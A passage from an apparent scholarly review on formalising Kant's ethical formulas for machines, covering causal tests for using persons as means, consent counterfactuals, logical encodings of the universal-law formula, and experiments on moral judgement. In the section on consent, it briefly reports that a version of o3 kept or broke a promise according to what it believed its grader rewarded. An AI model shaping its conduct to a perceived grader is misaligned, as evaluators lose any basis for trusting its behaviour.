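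The two actions conflict because *b* cannot both cross and stay on the pavement, so the left half of the formula is false. The right half is true because *b*'s reasons include "no cars are coming" and *a*'s include "a car is coming", which cannot both be true. The plans are therefore consistent. Pulling *b* back is coercive, but it respects *b*'s autonomy because *b* never planned to walk in front of a car.

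Kim and colleagues treat informed consent as part of a person's plan. If someone volunteers for a drug trial knowing that the drug may cause illness, their plan already allows for the illness and does not conflict with it. Unethical plans do not count, so the principle permits acts of self-defence that the causal test forbids.

The principle also forbids pushing the man from the footbridge, without needing a list of what affects him. He presumably has plans that his death would prevent, and nothing in his reasons for them rules out the bystander's reasons for pushing him. By the same reasoning, the principle forbids diverting the trolley towards one person to save five, because it protects people's plans from interference whether or not the interference uses anyone.

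It may even forbid leaving the lever alone. In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car, and the driver violates the pedestrian's autonomy by failing to brake. The bystander's failure to pull the lever is just as incompatible with the plans of the five people on the track. If the cases are parallel, the bystander has no permissible option.

The braking example also shows that "possible" is a weak requirement. A second car is following closely and might crash into the first if it stops suddenly. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking is consistent with the second driver's plans because a collision is not certain, even if avoiding one is improbable. Braking would therefore satisfy the autonomy principle whether the chance of a crash were 1% or 99%. Their separate utilitarian principle could account for the difference, but they do not apply it here because braking is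 the only option that respects autonomy.

### Consent as a counterfactual condition

Like the causal test, Kleingeld's definition involves a what-if question. To check whether an agent makes its use of someone conditional on that person's consent, one can set consent to false and see whether the agent still acts. The model below illustrates this check but is not Kleingeld's own.

Lindner and Bentzen's models cannot answer the question as they stand, because their actions have no equations. To ask what the agent would have done without consent, the modeller has to add an equation for the agent's policy. Suppose that three people run the same experiment on a willing subject, and that *trouble* is true when unwilling subjects would cause difficulties:

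```
researcher:            experiment := consents
indifferent dictator:  experiment := true
selective dictator:    experiment := consents ∨ ¬trouble
```

The selective dictator, a version of Blöser's dictator, uses anyone who consents and would also use people who don't if they caused no trouble. In the actual situation, *consents* and *trouble* are both true.

| Does the agent run the experiment? | Actual situation | *consents* set to false | *consents* and *trouble* both set to false |
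|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | yes | no | no |
| Indifferent dictator | yes | yes | yes |
| Selective dictator | yes | no | yes |

All three agents do the same thing to the subject with the same results, so if they also had the same goals, the causal test would give the same verdict on each. Setting *consents* to false exposes the indifferent dictator, who would act anyway. The selective dictator holds back after a refusal only because refusals are a nuisance, so exposing this one also requires changing the case so that refusals are no longer a nuisance.

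The phrase "as a matter of moral principle" therefore requires more than one counterfactual. The agent must still refrain when consent is missing, however its other interests change. Nobody can check every such change in a real agent, and even if the agent refrained every time, that would not quite prove that it acts on principle. Kleingeld's dictator might take only willing subjects because she finds it funny. If she always found it funny, she would pass every test that didn't change that preference, but Kleingeld would still say that she uses people as she pleases.

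The test also requires choosing which variable to change. Kleingeld describes a careful researcher, Immanuela, who believes that all her subjects have consented. In one case, the subject's identical twin has signed the form as a trick. If we set the subject's consent to false and leave the trick in place, Immanuela still runs the experiment, but Kleingeld says she does not use the subject merely as a means. The intervention should therefore change Immanuela's belief about the consent, which does lead her to stop the experiment.

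Beliefs are not always an excuse. Another critic, Irina Schumski, describes a man who believes that a woman consents to sex although her visible discomfort should tell him otherwise. He might stop if he believed that she did not consent, so a test that changes his belief would wrongly clear him. Kleingeld holds him responsible because he failed to obtain genuine consent. To detect this failure, the model needs a second test, which changes the woman's actual consent and checks whether his belief changes with it. His belief fails this test because he ignores the evidence. Immanuela's belief would normally pass and fails only because someone deceived her.

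### What the condition would demand of a machine

Adding a *consents* entry to HERA's files would not be enough, because the modeller could fill it in once and the machine would never have to ask anyone. A robot that met Kleingeld's condition would first have to recognise that its plan uses a person. It would then have to tell that person what the plan is for and what it involves, and judge whether they understand and are competent to decide. If they refused, it would have to find another way, wait or give up the goal. Kant lets servants end their contracts, so the robot would also have to notice if someone changed their mind partway through.

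Kleingeld's condition would forbid the hospital robot from locking a caretaker in the boiler room to fetch a drug, even if the drug were for the caretaker, a case the causal test permits. The robot could ask him to step aside. But a care robot would meet many people who cannot give genuine consent, such as patients with advanced dementia, and it would need a reliable way to distinguish helping them from using them. Philosophers have not yet agreed on one, as the disagreement over the jogger shows.

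A developer could test a robot's policy in a simulator by having people refuse consent while varying the robot's rewards. This resembles the behavioural test for intention, which fixes an outcome and checks whether the system still acts. A robot that accepts refusals only when it believes its grader rewards this would be like the selective dictator. The risk is realistic, since the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded.

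If machines have no principles of their own, the condition applies to the people who deploy them. One would then ask whether a hospital would switch the robot off for patients who object to it, and whether it would still do so if that cost money.

### The humanity formula and fairness metrics

*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) applies the humanity formula to software that makes decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. It compares fairness metrics, which are numerical measures of whether a model treats people fairly, often across groups defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex.

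Some fairness metrics depend only on a model's decisions. Demographic parity requires the decisions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if that attribute had been different, and individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. Other metrics measure the model's errors. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. Mougan and Brand consider error-based metrics utilitarian because they measure consequences, and decision-based metrics Kantian because they measure how the model behaves. They classify twelve of the fourteen group metrics in one survey as error-based.

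In their loan example, they argue that the bank does not use applicants merely as means because the applicants consent. They object, however, that the bank may still fail to treat applicants as ends by judging them on a single group characteristic. They cite a Black couple in North Carolina with high credit scores and ample savings, whose mortgage application failed because one of them was a contract worker. They object similarly to the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, which relied partly on each school's past results.

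The objection to judging people by their group is reasonable, but it doesn't fit demographic parity very well. A bank could satisfy that metric by approving applicants at random, without considering anyone as an individual. Mougan and Brand accept that meeting a quota is not enough. They also settle the question of mere use quickly. On Kleingeld's account, the bank must make its use of applicants conditional on their genuine consent, so it isn't enough that they apply voluntarily. An applicant who does not know that the software penalises contract work has arguably not given that consent.

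Counterfactual fairness comes closest to the test for consent, because it also changes one fact about a person and checks whether the decision changes. The decision should stay the same when that fact is race or sex, but when consent is changed to refusal, an agent that was going to use the person should stop.

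## The role of causality in encoding the universal-law formula

Kant's universal-law formula requires imagining a world in which everyone acts on the agent's maxim. This is a much larger change than in a test for consent, which changes one fact about one person and checks what the agent would do. Programs for the universal-law formula also rely on causality, but they use it to work out whether the action would still achieve its purpose in that world, and don't need to work out who is being used.

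### A purpose that fails when everyone shares the maxim

Kant says that willing an immoral maxim as a universal law leads to a contradiction, but he leaves unclear what kind. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) compares three readings. On the logical reading, if everyone in need made false promises, nobody would accept promises, so making a false promise would become impossible. This works for conventions such as promising. But killing depends only on the laws of nature, and no amount of killing makes killing impossible, so it is hard to show on this reading that a mother who kills children that cry at night to get some sleep acts wrongly. On the teleological reading, an immoral maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the role of self-love in preserving life. Korsgaard objects that a man considering suicide doesn't need that purpose and can will a world without it.

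Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the contradiction is that the maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. For Kant, willing an end means regarding yourself as its cause, which includes willing the means. A borrower who wills that everyone make false promises to get loans wills a world in which nobody can get a loan that way, while relying on a false promise to get one.

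A causal model like Lindner and Bentzen's can represent this, although they don't use theirs for the purpose. Let *promise* be Karli's false promise to repay a loan, and let *everyoneLies* be a background variable for whether everyone who needs money makes such promises:

```
trust := ¬everyoneLies
money := promise ∧ trust
```

| Situation | promise | everyoneLies | trust | money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
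| What actually happens | true | false | true | true |
| Intervention: *promise* set to false | false | false | true | false |
| Intervention: *everyoneLies* set to true | true | true | false | false |

As the second row shows, the promise is a but-for cause of getting the money, but it no longer works once everyone lies. The model does not represent what is good or bad for the lender.

The result of the universal-law test can depend on whether it checks that the agent's purpose is achieved or that the agent's action causes it to be achieved. The philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that a duty to help the poor would be self-contradictory, because if everyone helped them there would be no poor left to help. Korsgaard answers that the helper's purpose is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty satisfies that purpose in a better way. The helper's own gift would make no difference in that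 world, but the helper's will would not be thwarted.

To cover violence, Korsgaard adds that wanting something includes wanting to keep it. Someone who murders a rival for a job could not hold it securely if everyone did the same, because other people want jobs too. This argument does not work against killing for revenge, where the killer wants only the immediate result, or against suicide as an escape from misery. Korsgaard says the humanity formula handles cases of revenge and hatred without difficulty.

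### Early encodings

Kroy's partial formalisation of 1976 does not represent purposes, so it cannot test whether a purpose would fail. According to Singh, its central rule is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This rule prevents people from making exceptions of themselves, but it is satisfied whether everybody may lie or nobody may, so it cannot show that lying is wrong.

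The three approaches that Powers proposed in 2006 would treat the false promise differently. Ordinary deduction needs a fixed fact connecting false promises with the loss of trust. A nonmonotonic system could start from the rule that people normally believe promises and drop it when lying becomes common. A system based on belief revision could add the universal law to its beliefs, revise those that no longer fit and check whether the maxim can be kept. The nonmonotonic version seems best suited to this example, since people usually continue to trust promises even if a few people lie. According to Olson, Powers recognised that the practice of promising survives occasional breaches.

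Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, wrote a universalising test in the same modal notation as the autonomy principle. If agent *a* takes the reasons C to justify the action A, the plan passes only if:

```
◇ₐ P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )
```

In words, *a* can rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone with these reasons to act on them while *a*'s own reasons still hold. Suppose a customer steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would put their watches under glass and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails.

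The logic does not predict how shops would react to widespread theft. Kim and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and suggest asking shop owners.

### Singh's proofs in Isabelle

Singh works in dyadic deontic logic, where O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in the context B. A maxim M consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G, as in "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money." Simplified slightly, the definitions for an agent *s* are:

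```
s wills M               if C holds, s does A
M is effective          s wills M if and only if G comes about
M is not universalisable   if everyone wills M, M is not effective
```

Singh then adds the universal-law formula as an axiom that prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. The addition takes about 100 lines of code. Nitpick, a tool that searches for small models, confirmed that the axiom did not already follow from the underlying logic and was consistent with it.

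If everyone wills the maxim, the agent does too, so the test only has to check whether the goal comes about, even though the "if and only if" seems to add a but-for condition that the goal must fail when the agent does not will the maxim. This fits Korsgaard's answer about charity. It also means that the test would prohibit taking a useless cold remedy, which is foolish but not immoral.

Singh argues that lying defeats the liar's goal if everyone does it. A lie works only if someone believes it, and if everyone lies about some statement, nobody believes that statement. The argument does not apply to jokes, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it.

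However, the printed proofs do not follow this reasoning. The proof about lying includes the assumptions that the maxim is a lie and that universal lying destroys belief, but the commands that carry out the proof use neither. They use only the maxim's form and the assumptions that it is well formed and that its circumstances hold. The same commands would therefore prove that watering one's plants is prohibited, if that maxim counted as well formed.

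The fault seems to be in the definition of "well formed". Singh wants to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already include the act and the goal. As printed, the definition requires "if C, then A" and "if C, then G" to be false in every possible world. In ordinary logic, "if C, then A" is false only when C is true and A is false. So nobody ever performs the act of a well-formed maxim, and nobody wills the maxim in Singh's sense. The statement "if everyone wills M, M is not effective" is then true because its first half is always false, so the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim.

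The proof that joking is permissible uses the same assumptions about form and circumstances, so the axiom prohibits joking too. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not prohibited", the assumptions about jokes must contradict one another, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

Requiring only that the circumstances can hold without the act or the goal would be closer to Singh's explanation. The intended argument about lying then works when checked by hand, but the revised axiom would need a new consistency check.

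Singh also considers a famous objection to Kant, in which a murderer comes to your door looking for a victim who is hiding inside. Critics say that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so the formula forbids the lie. Korsgaard replies that this murderer conceals his plans and assumes you don't know who he is, so he would still believe you. Singh's system classifies the lie as permissible. But according to a comment beside the proof, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. The result is therefore no evidence for Korsgaard's reply.

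Singh devised eight tests to measure faithfulness to Kant. Plain deontic logic failed all of them. Kroy's version, which Singh programmed for comparison, passed two because it added something to the underlying logic and made obligations hold for everyone. Singh's own system passed all eight, which include representing maxims, never producing contradictory obligations, and being able to prohibit both conventional acts such as false promising and natural acts such as killing. No test checks whether the system permits an innocent act, so the tests could not reveal that it prohibits too much.

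### Olson's logic of willing, causing and acting for a purpose

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, published in April 2026, represents causes explicitly. It has a predicate for doing an action and three main operators. *Wills* relates an agent to what the agent wills, *Causes* relates an action or omission to a result, and *For* joins an action or omission to its purpose to form a maxim. Six rules give the operators their meaning.

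| Rule | In plain words |
|---|---|
| R1 | If an action causes a result and someone does the action, the result comes about |
| R2 | Anyone who wills something does not will its opposite |
| R3 | If one thing implies another, anyone who wills the first wills the second |
| R4 | Willing anything has preconditions, such as being alive |
| R5 | Anyone who acts for a purpose does the action and wills the purpose |
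| R6 | If someone acts for a purpose, the action causes the purpose |

To universalise a maxim, Olson replaces the names in it with variables. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose become "every", while names that occur only in the action become "some". Karli's maxim is to make Jan a false promise of repayment in order to have money to travel. Its universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

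A maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the background facts and the assumptions that the agent wills the universal law and wills to act on the maxim. *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* similarly interprets the formula as requiring that one be able to will a maxim both as one's own and as a universal law.

The false-promise proof needs three background facts:

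- Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes the promise.
- Lenders believe promises only if nobody makes a false one.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law, that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise.
2. Someone else wants travel money, so under this law somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills this too.
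3. If anybody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises, so Karli also wills that nobody believes them.
4. A promise that nobody believes gets nobody any money. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not get her the money.
5. By R2, she does not will that her false promise gets her the money.
6. But Karli also wills to act on her maxim. By R6, acting on it implies that her promise does get her the money, so by R3 she wills that as well.
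7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so her maxim is impermissible.

This captures the practical contradiction well. Karli relies on a causal link in line 6 that she has willed away in line 4.

However, the contradiction appears even without the universal law. If Karli acts on her maxim, she gets the money by making a false promise. The promise works only if Jan believes it, and Jan believes it only if nobody, including Karli, makes a false promise. The background facts therefore make every successful false promise impossible, and lines 1 to 4 are not needed to derive the contradiction. In reality, false promises often succeed, and Korsgaard points out that practices can survive some violations of their rules, though not universal violation.

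The proof improves if it assumes that lenders believe promises unless everyone who wants the money makes false ones. Karli can then deceive Jan in the actual world, and her purpose fails only under the universal law. Olson acknowledges the underlying problem and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most", because "all" and "some" are too crude to represent how trust breaks down.

Olson's murder example does depend on universalising. Karli plans to murder Jan to take Jan's job and keep it securely. The example assumes that her plan works only if nobody murders her, and that someone else wants the job. Under the universal law, that person would murder Karli, so her plan would fail. If Karli wanted only revenge on Jan, this argument would not apply, because her goal would not depend on keeping a job.

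### Side effects and the duty to help

Under rule R3, an agent wills everything that follows from what the agent wills. Olson applies this rule to ordinary facts about the world as well as to truths of logic. In the trolley case, the five survive only if the bystander pulls the lever, and pulling it kills the sixth person. A bystander who wills that the five survive therefore wills the sixth person's death, even if the bystander would gladly prevent it, so the logic provides no way to distinguish a means from a foreseen side effect.

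This doesn't affect the false-promise proof, but it would matter if the same logic were applied to the humanity formula. If Lindner and Bentzen's goal set included everything an agent wills, the sixth person's death would become a goal, and both readings would forbid pulling the lever.

R3 also leads to a contradiction if the background facts include that Karli has no travel money. Ordinary logic counts any "if … then" statement with a false first half as true, so "if Karli has travel money, she has none" is true. By willing to have the money, Karli would then also will not to have it, which R2 rules out. The modeller therefore has to leave her lack of money out of the background facts, even though that is what she wants to change. One could restrict R3 to a list of causal laws, but side effects follow from causal laws too.

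Olson's treatment of helping others goes further than Lindner and Bentzen's, whose test permits Bob to let Alice drown. Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Nobody can stay alive without some help, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive, even though by R4 she has to be alive to will anything.

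The contradiction here concerns a precondition of willing, whereas in the false-promise example it concerns the link between the action and its purpose. Olson uses this difference to distinguish wide duties from strict ones, which the causal test for whether an action uses people cannot do.

The proof yields an odd duty, though. Olson defines doing an action for a purpose as obligatory when omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. Since Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, she must help someone for the sake of leisure. By R6, acting on this duty requires that helping cause her leisure, which it usually doesn't. If the background facts include that helping takes up her free time, her obligatory maxim is also impermissible. Karli likewise has a duty to refrain from making false promises, and to do so for the purpose of getting travel money.

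The natural conclusion from the proof is that Karli must give up the maxim of never helping. That conclusion does not explain why she should help. Kant's answer is that she should make other people's ends her own.

### The wording of the maxim

Each of these tests starts from a maxim someone has already put into words. Singh discusses a man who reasons, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone with that name did so, most lies would still work, so the maxim passes. Excluding names as morally irrelevant would require deciding in advance which circumstances are relevant. Singh accepts this as a limitation.

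For this reason, Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims and replaces names with variables. But details can also enter through the description of the action or purpose. Karli could describe her purpose as getting money to attend a particular wedding. If only two people want money for that wedding, then under the more realistic assumption about trust, their two false promises will hardly stop lenders from believing borrowers. Olson grants that descriptions can change verdicts, and notes that the logic might permit Karli's murder of Jan if it were described in the maxim as destroying "a collection of cells".

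Hooker and Kim require a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning allows. In their example, an ambulance driver is late for a meeting with his boss and uses his siren to get through heavy traffic. Few drivers are in exactly that position, so the siren would still work if all of them did the same. But he would also use it if he were late to collect his children, so his real reasons are that being on time is important and that he will be late without the siren. If every ambulance driver used sirens for those reasons, the city would crack down on the practice.

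This safeguard is useful because we can test it by changing a detail and seeing whether the agent acts differently. If Karli would make the same false promise in order to pay for any other trip, the wedding is not part of her reason. The test does not help with a driver who really would use the siren only for his boss, or with someone who describes a murder truthfully but leaves out what matters.

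In Singh's example, a military drone is deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory, and shrapnel is likely to hit civilians in the hospital next door. Singh's suggested maxim mentions the hospital, but the drone would pursue the same purpose by the same means if the maxim mentioned only the factory. Sanwoolu proposes that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind current language models, could form maxims that include the morally important facts. The model would then make much of the moral judgement before the test began.

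### What each approach has to know in advance

Olson fairly criticises Lindner and Bentzen for relying on a subjective notion of affect, since one entry for the man on the footbridge can reverse the verdict. The universal-law systems don't need a list of who is affected, but they do need other information.

| Approach | Facts it needs | Judgements the modeller makes |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and Bentzen | What causes what in this situation | Who counts, what is good or bad for them, what the goals are |
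| Singh | How people respond when everyone acts on the maxim | Which circumstances, act and goal belong in the maxim |
| Olson | What other people will, when an action works, what willing requires | How to describe the action and purpose |
| Kim and colleagues, universalising test | Whether the reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them | Which reasons are really the agent's |

Olson has made the modeller's work easier to check, because the facts in the last three rows can be tested more readily than an affect relation. A researcher could study how many defaults it takes before lenders stop trusting borrowers, but no such study could settle whether landing on a trolley track already counts as affecting someone. The modeller must still judge what matters morally, but part of that judgement is now made in wording the maxim rather than in listing effects, and Olson accepts that moral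 intuition may still be necessary there.

The two formulas also lead to different verdicts once encoded. In the table, the universal-law verdicts follow Korsgaard's practical reading, with corrected assumptions about trust, and the other formula's verdicts follow Lindner and Bentzen's Reading 1.

| Case | Universal-law formula | Causal test for the humanity formula |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | forbids | forbids |
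| Honest loan, repaid on Friday | permits | forbids, if waiting is bad for the lender |
| Murdering a rival for a job | forbids, if the purpose includes keeping it | forbids |
| Killing for revenge | finds no contradiction | forbids |
| Suicide to escape misery | finds no contradiction | forbids |
| Never helping anyone | forbids | permits |

If Kant's formulas yield the same duties, these disagreements point to errors in both encodings. The practical contradiction test works best for ruling out actions that exploit a practice others maintain, while the causal test can rule out injuring someone even when the injurer would still achieve their purpose if everyone did the same.

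Korsgaard sees a connection between the formulas in cases of exploitation. A false promise works because most borrowers are honest, so the liar uses their honesty as well as the lender. Under Reading 1, the honest borrowers are not means because nothing happens to them, so the lie fails the test only because of what it does to the lender. To represent Korsgaard's point, a causal model would need variables for what other people contribute to the plan. The model of the hikers who secretly follow a man down a mountain also lacked these variables.

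The universal-law formula seems easier to program than the humanity formula because it concerns the form of a maxim and needs no account of who is affected. Singh calls its practical reading canonical and thinks Kantians have nearly settled the debates about it. But Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an "overwhelming consensus" that the formula fails as a procedure for deciding which actions are right. The humanity formula is harder to formalise, but a program for it can start from what happens to a particular person. If a robot is about to push someone off a bridge, the effect on that person is easier to establish than the robot's maxim.

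## How people and language models judge the use of persons as means

Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by using someone. Experiments can provide evidence about this, though psychologists usually ask a slightly different question. They describe a harm that brings about something good, ask whether causing the harm was permissible, and compare the answers with those for a case where the same harm is only a side effect. Researchers have since given similar cases to language models.

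### Means and side effects in experiments on people

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. People judged harm more harshly when it was a means than when it was a side effect. The difference was much larger in studies where the agent touched the victim, for example by pushing them.

| Type of study | All studies | With contact | Without contact |
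|---|---|---|---|
| The same people rate both cases on a scale | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rate each case on a scale | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes-or-no answers | odds ratio 4.9 | misprinted | odds ratio 2.2 |

The first two rows give differences measured in standard deviations. An odds ratio of 4.9 means the odds of someone accepting the action were 4.9 times as high when the harm was a side effect. The paper's figure for yes-or-no answers with contact lies outside its own confidence interval. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

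Feltz and May quote figures for the usual pair of trolley cases, in which 85% of people accept pulling the switch and 12% accept pushing the man off the footbridge. The push involves both physical contact and using a person, and the switch involves neither, so this pair can't separate the two factors. Two other cases can, because the bystander only throws a switch in both. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five people, and the body of a large man standing on it stops the trolley. Man-in-Front adds a boulder behind the man that would stop the trolley even if he weren't there.

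Feltz and May tabulate four studies of this pair. The shares of participants who accepted throwing the switch in Loop and Man-in-Front were 48% and 62% in one study, 56% and 72% in another, 89% for both cases in a third, and 77% for both in a fourth. Reading 1 forbids Loop if the modeller lists being hit as bad for the man, because without him the five would die. It permits Man-in-Front, because the boulder would save them anyway. In two of the studies, fewer people accepted the action in Loop, as Reading 1 predicts. But in three of the four, most participants accepted it in Loop, where Reading 1 forbids it. Reading 2 forbids the action in both cases, which fits these answers even less well.

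Reading 1 gets the direction right partly because of a weakness in but-for causation. If the man in front of the boulder is heavy enough to stop the trolley himself, it never reaches the boulder, and his body saves the five. His body would count as a cause of the rescue under Halpern's fuller definition, so Reading 1 would forbid both actions if it used that definition. People who judge the cases differently may be thinking about what the bystander needed, as Kerstein's definition of use requires.

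The causal test has no variable for contact, so it can't explain why people accept Loop much more readily than the footbridge. Feltz and May consider several explanations. Contact might just draw attention to the agent's use of the victim, or people might react to a violent act as a whole. Or about half of people might care strongly about the distinction and the rest not at all, which would produce a moderate average effect.

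They reject the view that the distinction plays no role, because a small effect remains without contact and some studies find an effect even when only property is harmed. In one example, spilled bleach is flowing towards five rare books. Diverting the bleach so that it ruins a sixth book seems more acceptable than using someone else's book to divert it.

Feltz and May also discuss studies of euthanasia in which people's judgements depended most on whether the patient had asked to die, and it made no difference whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect. This suggests that a test without a variable for consent leaves out a factor people rely on heavily, at least in medical cases.

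### Inferring what the agent intended

Cushman and Young (2011) give evidence that the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgement by changing what people think the agent intended. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built a mathematical model of this process in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. In their model, an agent intended an outcome if removing it from the decision problem would change the agent's best choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later developed this idea in a definition that holds outcomes fixed.

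An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can reason backwards from the action. The model starts with a low prior probability that the agent wants anyone dead and updates it with Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does. It then combines two scores, each between 0 and 1:

```
permissibility = 0.8 × (score for the absence of an intention to harm)
               + 0.2 × (score for lives saved minus lives lost)
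```

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people online about a man called Hank who diverts a trolley. The 11 versions of the story placed one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers, or at 0.95 when the model had three free parameters instead of five.

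All 11 versions had the same track layout, and so the same causal structure, yet the answers varied widely. Participants were most likely to think that Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track. This helps with an apparent problem for Reading 1, which permits diverting a trolley from one person towards five if the only goal is to save the one. People seem to doubt that this could be the only goal. If the modeller adds the five deaths to the goal set, as these participants might, Reading 1 forbids the action.

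The high correlation doesn't show that the model explains how people judge means and side effects, because the experiment didn't include Loop. For Loop, the model implies that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared this result only with earlier published findings.

They also describe a case that requires judging a whole plan. A trolley is heading for one person. Throwing a first switch would send it towards five people, but throwing a second would then send it down an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible unless the agent also means to throw the second. They expected people to find throwing both switches permissible but had not yet tested this.

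### Difficult dilemmas and blame for robots

HERA's developers have also run experiments, though none directly tests the Kantian principle. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) compared three dilemmas. In the trolley case, and when doctors must choose between a pregnant woman and her triplets, each option harms someone whom the other would spare, so HERA's Pareto principle permits either choice. On an overloaded boat, the biggest man dies whatever the crew do and only the other three can be saved, so the utilitarian and Pareto principles both require throwing him out. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore expected people to find the boat dilemma easier than the other two.

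Kuhnert and colleagues showed 60 people online each pair of dilemmas and asked which was harder. The trolley and pregnancy cases tied at 30 votes each. Participants judged the pregnancy case harder than the boat case by 38 votes to 22, and the trolley case harder than the boat case by 44 to 16. The researchers report both differences as significant, but an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.052 for the pregnancy and boat comparison, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also rated on a slider how much harder their choice was, and those ratings did not differ significantly.

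The trolley and boat result is fairly strong evidence that people found the boat case easier, but weaker evidence that causal structure is the reason. The stories also differ in other ways, and the instructions told participants to aim at saving lives, which already favours throwing the man out. People can also find a choice easy without thinking it right.

In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had 30 students talk to Immanuel, a robot head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel described choices that four other robots had faced. One could lie to an elderly man to get him to exercise and eat better, and another could let a child watch a film that the parent had forbidden. A third had received €10 too much change and could give it to an orphanage, but the cashier would have to make up the loss. The fourth could divert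 a runaway train from four miners towards one.

The students said what each robot should do, learned what it had done and rated how much blame it deserved. The table gives median blame out of 100. The last two columns show the results of applying Lindner and Bentzen's definitions and are not from the study. These results are based on the assumption that the parent's frustration, the cashier's loss and the single miner's death are bad for those people but do not help the robot achieve its goal.

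| Action | Students in favour | Blame for doing it | Blame for not doing it | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the man | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 | permits | permits |
| Allow the film | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 | permits | forbids |
| Donate the €10 | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 | permits | forbids |
| Divert the train | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 | permits | forbids |

Only the differences in blame for the film and the donation were significant after correction for multiple tests. Reading 1 permits both actions, which the students blamed heavily. It would forbid the donation if the modeller listed keeping the money as bad in itself for the cashier. Reading 2 matches the students' judgements of the film and the donation but forbids diverting the train, which most of them wanted. For the film, they often said that the robot should follow its instructions or that the parent had the right to decide,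 and the causal test represents neither reason.

Wächter and Lindner also added up the median blame that robots following different theories would receive across the four cases. A utilitarian robot would get 215 points, one following familiar rules such as "do not lie" would get 60, and one following a ranking of values would get between 40 and 65. Wächter and Lindner partly derived the ranking from the same blame ratings, which makes its low total less impressive. The sample of students was also small, and each student saw only one outcome per dilemma.

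People may not want robots to follow the same rules as humans. Earlier American studies found that people blame robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report a similar pattern in Japan. A robot using Reading 2 would never divert the trolley towards one person to save five, so people would probably blame it more than a human who made the same choice.

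Agreement with people's intuitions does not show that a moral principle is right, because most people can be wrong. A principle that only reproduced their judgements could never be used to correct them. Those judgements can also depend on things that look morally irrelevant, such as the order in which people consider dilemmas. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) try to explain why judging one dilemma can change people's view of the next, an effect that often disappears when the order is reversed. These experiments can test Lindner and Bentzen's guess about what people ordinarily mean, but they can't show whether a machine should follow either reading.

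### An early test of language models

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used causal graphs to write dilemmas that differ from the usual trolley cases. In one graph, the action causes a harm, which then causes something good. In another, the action causes the harm and the good separately. They also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent caused it or failed to stop someone else from causing it. GPT-4 filled in the details, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each.

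The team then asked 100 people to rate 80 of these items, taken from ten scenarios with mild harms. Harm as a means lowered permissibility ratings by an estimated 0.09 (95% credible interval 0.03 to 0.16) compared with harm as a side effect. Avoidable harm lowered them by 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) compared with harm that would have happened anyway. Participants also thought agents intended a harm more when it was a means or when it was avoidable.

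The causal test also treats unavoidable harms more leniently, as in the boat case. But in Lindner and Bentzen's models, it never forbids refraining from action. These participants, however, did not judge failing to prevent a harm more leniently than causing it. This finding may not extend to letting someone drown, because the omissions in the experiment involved failing to stop another person. Cushman and Young report that people ordinarily judge killing to be worse than letting someone die.

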